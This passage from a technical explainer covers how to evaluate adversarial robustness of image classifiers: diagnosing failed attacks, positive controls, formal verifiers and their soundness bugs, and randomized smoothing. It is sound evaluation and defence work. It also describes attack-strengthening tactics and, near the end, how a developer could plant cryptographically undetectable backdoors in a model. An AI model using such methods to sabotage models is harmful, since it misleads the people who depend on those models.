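| Extra rejection class | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 2%, 20% | 3% |

For distillation, the main fix was to use the logits instead of the softmax. For k-winners-take-all, Pintor's team averaged the gradient over 2,000 noisy copies of the image, kept the best image and ran the attack for longer. Two indicators were still on for some images after these changes, so even 9% may be too high.

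Auto-PGD chooses its own step sizes, but it did not remove the need for diagnosis. It left the distilled network at 99% with cross-entropy and the detector at 68% with the DLR loss. On the defence with a rejection class, the model's scores were often nearly equal, so the denominator of the DLR loss became very small and the attack stalled.

None of the six indicators triggered for two comparison models, an ordinary network with 0% accuracy under attack and an adversarially trained one with 48%, which is some evidence that the indicators don't simply react to robust models. But Pintor and colleagues chose most of the seven defences because other researchers had already shown that the original evaluations were wrong. The results therefore show that the indicators can detect known mistakes, but not how often they would catch new ones.

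### Six robust models that failed the unconstrained test

Pintor and colleagues then tested six published robust models with Auto-PGD. The unconstrained attack failed on two to five of the ten images for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth, by Stutz and colleagues. At ε = 8/255, the five models had measured accuracies of 47% to 65%, and the sixth had 90%. No other indicator was triggered for any of the six.

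Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, which is a fair criticism of the attacks. If an attack can't fool a model on an image even when allowed to change the image completely, its failure at 8/255 is almost no evidence that the model is robust on that image. This applies to every image tested on Stutz's model, so the 90% figure is not good evidence of robustness.

The unconstrained test does not show that the measured accuracies are wrong. An image with a different label exists somewhere among all possible images, but the test doesn't show whether there is one within 8/255 of the photograph. A search far from the photograph can also fail for reasons that don't matter close to it. Auto-PGD normally starts with a step of 2ε. If ε covers the whole pixel range, the first step sets every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to its minimum or maximum. The gradient may be poor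 at the resulting image even if it is good near the photograph.

The unconstrained attack can help estimate how much of a model's measured robustness is in doubt. Suppose the model's accuracy under attack is 62%, the unconstrained attack fails on 4 of 10 images, and the attack at 8/255 fails on those four too. If the same proportion holds for the whole test set, 40 of the 62 points come from images on which the attack's failure is weak evidence of robustness. With only ten images, however, the true proportion could be from about 12% to 74%. Repeating the test on a few hundred images would give a much better estimate, and attacking the affected images with a different loss would show whether the accuracy falls.

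A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, even if the model was trained with a well-established method. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients with certain batch sizes, learning rates and weights on its robustness term.

A search can pass the unconstrained test and still fail when the perturbation is limited. Zhang and colleagues examined a defence that combines a network's predictions from several layers and from noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. An unlimited attack aimed at "cat" turned a blank image into something with cat-like features, which seemed to show that gradients worked well. But they worked poorly within ε = 8/255, where AutoAttack left 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Zhang and colleagues' best single attack left 11.3%.

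### A positive control

A positive control tests the attack on a case where the evaluator knows success is possible. The simplest version is to remove the defence and attack the remaining network. Carlini and colleagues recommend this because an attack that fails on an undefended network is probably broken. But success on the undefended network doesn't show that the attack can cope with the defence.

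Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a control that keeps the defence in place. For each test image, it works as follows:

1. Draw 999 random images well inside the perturbation set, and one at a corner of it, where every pixel value has moved by the full ε.
2. Pass these images and the original through every layer of the network except the last.
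3. Train a new last layer with two classes, so that it puts the corner image in one class and all the others in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
4. Rescale the new logits to the range of the old ones, because some attacks fail when logits are very large or very small.
5. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the new classifier.

The corner image is a known adversarial example within ε, so if an attack finds none, the search has failed. The attack's score is the share of test images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also try random search, and if it succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to show anything.

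Zimmermann's team applied the test to 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. The original attacks on 11 of them scored below 0.95. The original attack on a defence by Sarkar and colleagues scored only 0.04. The code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann's team fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

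The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluator had given it the network's prediction instead of the correct label, so the attack corrected the network's mistake on some misclassified images. The test missed this error because the altered classifier is always right about the original image. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann's team could not make the test harder.

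All 13 evaluations were flawed, so the experiment shows that the test often detects weak attacks but can't show how often it rejects good ones. Four of the improved attacks also scored below 0.95, although they had broken their defences. An attack can therefore fail this test and still be good enough to expose a weak model. Finding a planted image also doesn't guarantee that the attack would find every adversarial example in the original network.

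The test's difficulty also matters. Zimmermann and colleagues adjust it by moving the boundary between the two classes closer to the corner image, which leaves fewer images for the attack to find. They start with the hardest version and make it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then compare the result with random search. PGD had reduced one defence's accuracy to 32.32%, Auto-PGD to 8.16% and FAB to 0.71%. As the test became harder, the scores of PGD and Auto-PGD fell while FAB's stayed at 1.0, so the test correctly identified FAB as the strongest of the three.

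The control is also limited for targeted attacks because it has only two classes. No third class can overtake the target or alternate with the source class in the lead, so an attack whose loss handles several rivals badly could still get a perfect score.

The test identified the problem with the defence that Zhang and colleagues studied. The original attack succeeded on only 60% of the altered classifiers, even though the unlimited attack had produced convincing pictures. Zhang and colleagues then improved the attack in stages. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, 500 steps of PGD lowered accuracy to 54.0%. Replacing the part that masked the gradient lowered it to 32.6%, and averaging over the defence's randomness lowered it to 27.5%. More steps, more averaging and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%.

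### Compare with attacks that use no gradients

An attacker with gradients can do everything an attacker without them can, so gradient-based attacks should succeed at least as often. If a gradient-free attack reaches a target that PGD missed, PGD's search failed on that image, which often means the model masks its gradients. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the results image by image. Averages can hide these failures, because PGD may succeed more often overall and still miss targets the other attack reaches.

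SPSA and Square Attack both need the model's scores. Square Attack makes random changes to the image and keeps those that improve the score. The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted label, so it works even if the scores are hidden or rounded. It starts from an image that the model already labels differently from the original and moves it closer to the original. A targeted attack can start from a photograph of the target class.

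When a gradient-free attack fails, that is usually weak evidence that the model is robust. Carlini and colleagues say that such attacks may need more than 100,000 queries to the model, and that randomized models often defeat them. These attacks can also get stuck on the same bumps in the loss as PGD. This happened to SPSA on the network with logit squeezing. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, marks a result as possibly flawed when the gradient-free Square Attack lowers accuracy further than the gradient-based attacks do. Pintor and colleagues caution that this check won't catch every flawed evaluation, since finding adversarial examples is harder without gradients.

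Pure random sampling is even weaker but easy to run. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand samples each, starting far from the original image and moving closer whenever a sample succeeds. If only one in a billion images in the perturbation set has the target label, a million samples have a 0.1% chance of finding one. Random sampling is therefore useful mainly when it succeeds, because a good attack should have found any error common enough to turn up at random.

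### From a log to a diagnosis

The following log is invented. An evaluator attacks a photograph of a deer with the target "frog" at ε = 8/255, using PGD with the logit loss and steps of 2/255. The program prints "target not reached after 100 steps", but it also saved the target margin and the strongest rival at every step.

| Step | Target margin | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11.2 | deer |
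| 10 | −3.1 | deer |
| 20 | −1.0 | horse |
| 40 | −0.9 | deer |
| 41 | −1.1 | horse |
| 70 | −0.8 | horse |
| 99 | −0.9 | deer |
| 100 | −1.0 | horse |

The margin was never positive, so the program did not discard a success. The gradient is nonzero at both the first and the last image, and $V$ is 0.4% at the original image, far below the 10% threshold. The best loss was 0.8 after both 90 and 100 steps, so $D$ is zero and the run looks finished. A run of 200 steps does no better. The attack used the complete system, so a stand-in did not cause the failure.

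All five indicators are off, but the last column suggests an explanation. "Deer" and "horse" alternate as the strongest rival, and the logit loss pushes down only one at a time. Testing this explanation takes little compute, so the evaluator does it before the unconstrained test. She repeats the 100-step run with a loss that pushes down every class that scores above the target. The new run reaches "frog" at step 33 with a margin of 0.2, and its best margin is 1.4.

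She saves the best image as an ordinary file and checks it with a separate program. The classifier labels it "frog", and no colour value differs from the original by more than eight levels. The first run was therefore a search failure, because it plateaued even though the perturbation set contained a successful image.

If the new loss had also stalled at −0.8, the evaluator would have continued with restarts, the unconstrained test, the positive control and a gradient-free attack. If the attack had passed the unconstrained test and the positive control but every attempt on the deer had still failed, she could report strong evidence that "frog" is hard to reach from this photograph at this ε, though only a verifier can establish that it is impossible to reach.

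### What to report about a failed attack

Other people can judge a failed attack only if they know what the evaluator tried. The report should include:

- the limit ε and how it measures distance, how the evaluator chose the images and targets, and whether the system labels ordinary photographs of each target class correctly;
- the attack code and its version, the loss, the step size, the number of steps and restarts, the starting points, and any averaging or stand-in model;
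- the rule for success, including any confidence threshold, and whether the attack returned its best image or its last one;
- the number of image and target pairs on which the attack failed, with the best target margin for each;
- the result of every check, including those that found nothing, with the number of images tested and the thresholds used;
- the score on the positive control together with the score of random search;
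- the combined result of all attacks on each image, as well as the result of each attack separately;
- the model, the code and the saved images, so that someone else can repeat the attack or try a better one.

The combined result can differ a lot from the separate ones. Suppose two attacks each reach the target on 30 of 100 images, with no overlap. Each attack alone fails on 70 images, but both fail on only 40. The report should list those 40 as "not reached by these attacks" and give the total number of steps run on each image.

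## Proving that a target class is out of reach

An attack can pass every check in the last section and still fail to make the classifier label a photograph of a deer "frog". A perturbation that the attack didn't try might still work, and ruling that out requires a verifier.

### The property for one target

A target class is out of reach if its margin $m_t(x')$ is positive nowhere in the perturbation set $S(x)$. The simplest way to prove this is to compare the target with the source class alone. If $z_y(x') - z_t(x')$ never falls below zero in the perturbation set, the target never has the highest logit. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a third class may have a higher logit than the target wherever the source class doesn't.

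For example, let the attacker control one number δ between −1 and 1. The target's logit is always 0, the source's is $1 - 2\delta$ and a third class's is $2\delta$. The source falls below the target only when δ exceeds 0.5, where the third class's logit is above 1. The target therefore never wins, even though neither rival beats it everywhere. A verifier that compared the target only with the source would stop at δ = 1, where the source trails the target by 1, but this point is not a counterexample because the third class wins there.

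The averaging argument for blocked classes also settles this case. The mean of the two rivals' logits is 0.5 for every δ, so one of them always beats the target. In general, it is enough to find non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1 and satisfy

$$\sum_{i \neq t} \lambda_i z_i(x') \ge z_t(x') \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x)$$

Putting all the weight on the source class gives the simple comparison between source and target again. If no single choice of weights works for the whole perturbation set, the verifier can divide that set into parts and use different weights in each.

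Most verification problems for image classifiers are about whether *any* wrong class can win, not just one chosen target. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the format used in the field's annual competition, where each specification describes a counterexample and the verifier tries to show that none exists. A robustness specification joins its conditions with "or", so a counterexample is a point where class 1 outscores the source class, or class 2 does, and so on. For a single target, the conditions are joined with "and", because the target has to outscore every other class at the same point.

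A proof that no allowed perturbation changes the classifier's label also proves that no target class can be reached. But if the verifier runs out of time, or finds a perturbation that produces a label other than the target "frog", we still don't know whether "frog" can be reached. An evaluator with a fixed target should therefore have the verifier check only whether any allowed perturbation produces that target.

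### Interval bounds and linear bounds

A small example shows how the proofs work. Take two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1, and suppose the source logit minus the target logit is

$$M = 3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Here ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The target is out of reach if $M$ never falls below zero.

Interval bounds track the smallest and largest values each quantity can take. Both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so both ReLUs lie between 0 and 2, and $M$ is at least $3 - 2 - 2 = -1$. Because this lower bound is negative, it doesn't show whether the target class can be reached. The bound is loose because it treats the two ReLUs as independent. For both to equal 2, $x_2$ would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. In a deep network, this looseness builds up from layer to layer.

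Linear bounds keep track of the shared inputs. If the input $u$ to a ReLU lies between $l < 0$ and $h > 0$, the output lies on or below the straight line that joins its two endpoints:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u) \le \frac{h\,(u - l)}{h - l}$$

With $l = -2$ and $h = 2$, the line is $1 + u/2$. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs cancels $x_2$ and leaves $2 + x_1$, so $M \ge 1 - x_1 \ge 0$. This is just enough to prove that the target can't overtake the source, though it doesn't rule out a tie. If the constant in $M$ were 2.5 instead of 3, the same calculation would give a lower bound of −0.5, which proves nothing, although the true minimum would be 0.5.

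A ReLU that raises the margin needs a lower bound instead, and any line $\alpha u$ with α between 0 and 1 is valid. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to make the final bound as tight as it can.

### Splitting into cases

A ReLU is active when it passes its input through and inactive when it outputs zero. Once we fix which ReLUs are active, $M$ is linear and its minimum is easy to find.

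| $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $M$ | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | $3 - 2x_1$ | 1 |
| positive | negative | $3 - x_1 - x_2$ | 1 |
| negative | positive | $3 - x_1 + x_2$ | 1 |
| negative | negative | 3 | 3 |

The margin $M$ is therefore at least 1 everywhere, which proves that the target class is out of reach. The minimum is exactly 1, because $M = 1$ whenever $x_1 = 1$.

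A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the range of $x_2$ into two equal pieces raises the interval bound from −1 to 0, cutting it into four raises the bound to 0.5, and cutting it into eight raises it to 0.75. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as the five-input networks in an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. Splitting every input is infeasible for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values.

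Splitting on ReLUs also takes a lot of computation, because each one can double the number of cases, and 30 ReLUs can produce more than a billion. Branch and bound avoids most of these cases. It computes a quick linear bound for each case, discards the case if the bound proves the property, and splits only the rest. ReLUs whose input has the same sign throughout the perturbation set need no splitting, which is one reason a small ε makes verification easier.

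Mixed-integer programming hands the same search to a general-purpose solver. It describes the output $v$ of each ReLU with a switch $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$v \ge 0, \qquad v \ge u, \qquad v \le h\,a, \qquad v \le u - l\,(1 - a)$$

If $a = 1$, these constraints force $v = u$, and if $a = 0$, they force $v = 0$. The solver looks for the inputs and switches that minimise $M$. If the switches may be fractions, the upper limit on $v$ becomes exactly the straight line from before, so the linear bound comes from solving the exact problem without the whole-number condition. To account for third classes, the evaluator adds the constraint $z_t \ge z_i$ for every other class $i$, and if no solution exists, the target is out of reach.

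No known method verifies every network quickly. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as are many hard problems in logic and scheduling.

### Three possible answers

A verifier can prove that the target class is out of reach, find a counterexample, or do neither because it stopped early or ran out of time. In the last case, whether the class can be reached remains unknown.

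How far these answers can be relied on depends on whether the tool is correct and complete. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a description of the verifier PyRAT that defines both terms. A tool is correct if its bounds always enclose the network's true outputs, and complete if it always reaches a yes or a no given enough time. A tool that only computes linear bounds can be correct without being complete. With the constant 2.5 in the example above, it would answer "unknown" however long it ran.

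Verifiers usually try an ordinary attack before they start on a proof, so "unknown" tends to mean that both failed. The 2026 competition shows that the proof is the harder part. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs PGD and then computes linear bounds, found 1,007 counterexamples, about 85% as many as the best tool, α,β-CROWN (1,182). It completed only 544 proofs, 27% as many as α,β-CROWN (1,982).

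An evaluator who gets "unknown" at one ε can still bound the smallest ε at which the target class is reachable by testing other values. A proof that the class is out of reach at one ε also holds at every smaller ε, and a counterexample remains valid at every larger one. If the verifier proves that "frog" is out of reach at 2/255 and an attack reaches it at 10/255, the smallest ε lies between those values, and further runs can narrow the range until one of them times out.

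### How much did attacks miss?

Exact verifiers first let researchers compare the changes that attacks find with the smallest change that works. Carlini, Katz and colleagues did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) on a very small MNIST network. They started from an image that Carlini and Wagner's attack had already pushed into a chosen target class, then repeatedly used a verifier to check whether a smaller change would also reach that class. The verifier did not finish every search, but in those it finished, the smallest possible change was on average about a tenth smaller than the attack's.

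That is a good result for the attack, but even a small excess matters near the limit. If the attack needs a change 10% larger than necessary, a target whose true distance is 7.5/255 will look out of reach at ε = 8/255. The same team used the verifier to check a defence and found that adversarial training had really increased the smallest change needed, by a factor of 4.2.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake used an exact search to determine whether an MNIST network could be fooled on each of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. It could be fooled on exactly 4.38% of them. PGD had found errors on 4.11%, and the best earlier proof method could only show that the figure was at most 5.82%, which left 171 images undecided. The exact search found counterexamples for 27 of these and proved that none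 existed for the other 144.

So most of the images on which PGD had failed, and which nobody had yet proved robust, were robust. But PGD had missed about 6% of the vulnerable images. Both studies are old and used small networks on which gradients worked well, so we can infer little from the gaps they found about a defence that masks its gradients.

### What verifiers can handle now

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. On the main set of 3,373 problems, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164, or 94%. This figure overstates its performance on images, because nearly a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and it solved all of those problems. The table gives its results on six sets of image problems.

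| Images | Networks | Time limit per problem | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNets, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet, 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformers, about 70,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | Convolutional networks trained to be verifiable | 6 minutes on average | 27 | 11 | 22 |
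| Traffic signs | Networks with weights of ±1, 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16, 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network has the best result, but in some of its problems the attacker can change only one pixel. The transformers are tiny and the attacker is limited to ε = 1/255, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of those problems unsolved.

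The organisers of these sets also chose hard problems. For CIFAR-100, they removed images that a basic linear bound could handle. For the transformers, they also removed images on which PGD found an error. The shares in the table therefore don't measure how often a verifier would succeed on an ordinary photograph.

A better estimate comes from the six networks in the fourth row. Their developer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 5% of the runs timed out. The results for two of the CIFAR-10 networks were:

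- At ε = 8/255, the smaller network classified 57.2% of clean images correctly. The verifier proved 35.5% robust and timed out on 1.3%, so the true robust accuracy is between 35.5% and 36.8%.
- At ε = 2/255, a wider network classified 85.4% of clean images correctly. The verifier proved 60.3% robust and timed out on 14.3%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%. The timeouts alone used more than 16 days of computation.

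These networks went through certified training, which uses bounds like the ones above to make later proofs easier. At 8/255, this greatly reduces accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network with ordinary adversarial training in the section on partner classes classified 82.92% of clean images correctly, compared with 57.2% here. Someone who wants to verify an existing classifier can't use certified training to make the proofs easier, and has to expect more timeouts.

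All these figures concern whether any wrong class can be reached. Ruling out a single target class is no harder in principle.

### When the proof itself is wrong

A verifier is a complicated program and may report a proof that doesn't hold, for example because of rounding. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the network runs in floating point, where results differ slightly between machines. A bound of exactly zero, like the linear one in the worked example, leaves no margin for rounding error. The 2026 competition therefore rechecked every counterexample by running the network in one fixed software environment. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the organisers let the tool keep its points but did not use the counterexample to overrule another tool's proof.

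Ordinary bugs are harder to notice. A wrong answer in the competition cancels the points from 15 correct ones, but the organisers usually learn that a proof is wrong only when another tool produces a counterexample. In 2023, a verifier called Marabou reported proofs for every problem in the transformer set, but its results were later found to be unsound. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in that set, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT may be better at these problems, or its proofs may be unsound too. The set contains few problems with known counterexamples, so the result is weak evidence for either explanation until someone checks the proofs independently.

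Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built a test for such bugs. They trained networks to make mistakes at points chosen in advance and to resist attacks everywhere else. If a verifier reports a proof for such a network, it must be wrong. (Zimmermann's team had also planted adversarial examples, but to test attacks, so theirs were meant to be found.)

The training loss had two competing parts. One pushed the network to give each planted point the wrong label, but only by a small logit margin of 0.01, because a larger margin made the point easier for attacks to find. The other was adversarial training on the rest of the perturbation set. When the network trained on only the newest attacks, fixing one error brought back older ones, so Zhou and colleagues also kept the attacks from the previous 300 rounds. In a comparison on four settings, networks trained on only the newest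 attacks ended up with no hidden counterexamples.

This produced 26 small networks, each with ten planted counterexamples. Zhou's team then attacked them with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the cases in which every attack failed, which left 206 of the 260 counterexamples.

For each of these 206, about five million steps of PGD found nothing although an adversarial example was there.

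The planted points are hard to find because the regions around them are small. On two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues measured how far a planted point was from the nearest image with the correct label. In the network with 25 input values and ε = 0.5, the average distance was 0.00026. A cube reaching that far in every direction would fill about one part in $10^{82}$ of the perturbation set. The real region may stretch further in some directions, but random sampling would still have practically no chance of finding it.

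This proves that even very strong attacks can miss adversarial examples that exist. It doesn't show how often that happens, because Zhou and colleagues trained the networks so that attacks would miss these errors, which ordinary training does not do, and then discarded every case in which this didn't work. Each input consisted of at most 75 random numbers, and there were only two classes.

The test exposed false proofs from three verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported proofs for networks with planted counterexamples. The error came from a shared software library that mishandled average pooling (a common way of shrinking an image inside a network) when the pooling windows overlapped or left gaps. The library's developers have since fixed it. The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs on a network with a different activation function and on both transformers, and its developers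 could only guess why. PyRAT reported no false proofs, but it could not run on the transformers.

The benchmark also shows how common the third answer is. On the networks with three convolutional layers, no verifier given 100 seconds could prove more than 20% of the cases that had no planted counterexample, even though the inputs had only 25 or 75 values.

The 2026 competition included a newer version of the test, with two networks and 60 problems. SuperSimple's PGD search found no counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, found 39. A thorough search can find errors that a standard attack misses. α,β-CROWN received one penalty on this set and NeuralSAT eight, though the competition counts missing counterexamples as well as false proofs.

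Important results are worth checking with two verifiers that share as little code as possible. A better solution, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Errors that no efficient search can find

The counterexamples in SoundnessBench are hidden from particular attacks, and a better attack might find them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under some standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant errors that no efficient algorithm can find.

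One construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The developer adds a component that changes the output if certain fine details of the input form a valid signature of the rest. With the key, the developer can slightly alter any image so that it carries a valid signature. Someone without the key who can only run the model can't feasibly find even one input on which its output differs from the original classifier's. Someone who inspects the network may notice the extra component, but would still have to forge a signature to trigger it.

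Another construction hides even the existence of the backdoor in simple models whose first layer consists of random features. The developer tampers only with the random numbers and trains the rest of the model normally. Under further assumptions about the difficulty of certain mathematical problems, no efficient test with access to the full network and the training data can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model. Goldwasser and colleagues use this construction to describe a classifier that has an adversarial example for every input, yet that nobody can efficiently distinguish from a robust one.

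The theorem implies that no set of checks that runs in reasonable time, including all those in the previous section, can catch every such case. A correct verifier can never prove that the tampered model is robust. If it could quickly prove this for the honest model, its answer would tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. So for these models, an efficient verifier has to answer "unknown" for nearly all the honest versions too.

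The theorem assumes a malicious developer, so it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such errors. It also doesn't weaken a completed proof from a correct verifier. If the verifier proves that no image in the perturbation set gets the target label, no backdoor can produce that label within the set.

### Randomised smoothing

When a network is too large for the methods above, researchers can prove a guarantee about a modified classifier instead of the network itself. The modified classifier in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) adds normally distributed noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label.

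Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let $p_y$ and $p_t$ be the shares of noisy copies that the network labels as the source class and the target. Moving the image a short distance can change these shares only by a limited amount, whatever the network looks like inside. Cohen and colleagues compare the winning class with the runner-up, but the same argument works for a chosen target. The target can't overtake the source as long as the Euclidean size of the change is below

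$$R_t = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_y) - \Phi^{-1}(p_t)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.25, $p_y$ = 90% and $p_t$ = 1%, this gives $R_t \approx 0.45$.

On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 2/255 to all 3,072 values has a Euclidean size of 0.43, so the guarantee covers ε = 2/255. At 8/255 the size can reach 1.74, far outside the guarantee.

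The method uses only the network's output labels, so it works at almost any scale. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images against changes of Euclidean size up to 0.5. Because they estimate the shares from a sample, each certificate holds with a high probability chosen in advance, such as 99.9%.

This guarantee covers only the majority vote, not the original network. An attack may still make the network output the target on a single image well within the certified distance, even though the vote would return the source class. The certificate is useful only if the deployed system takes the vote, which means running the network many times for every image.
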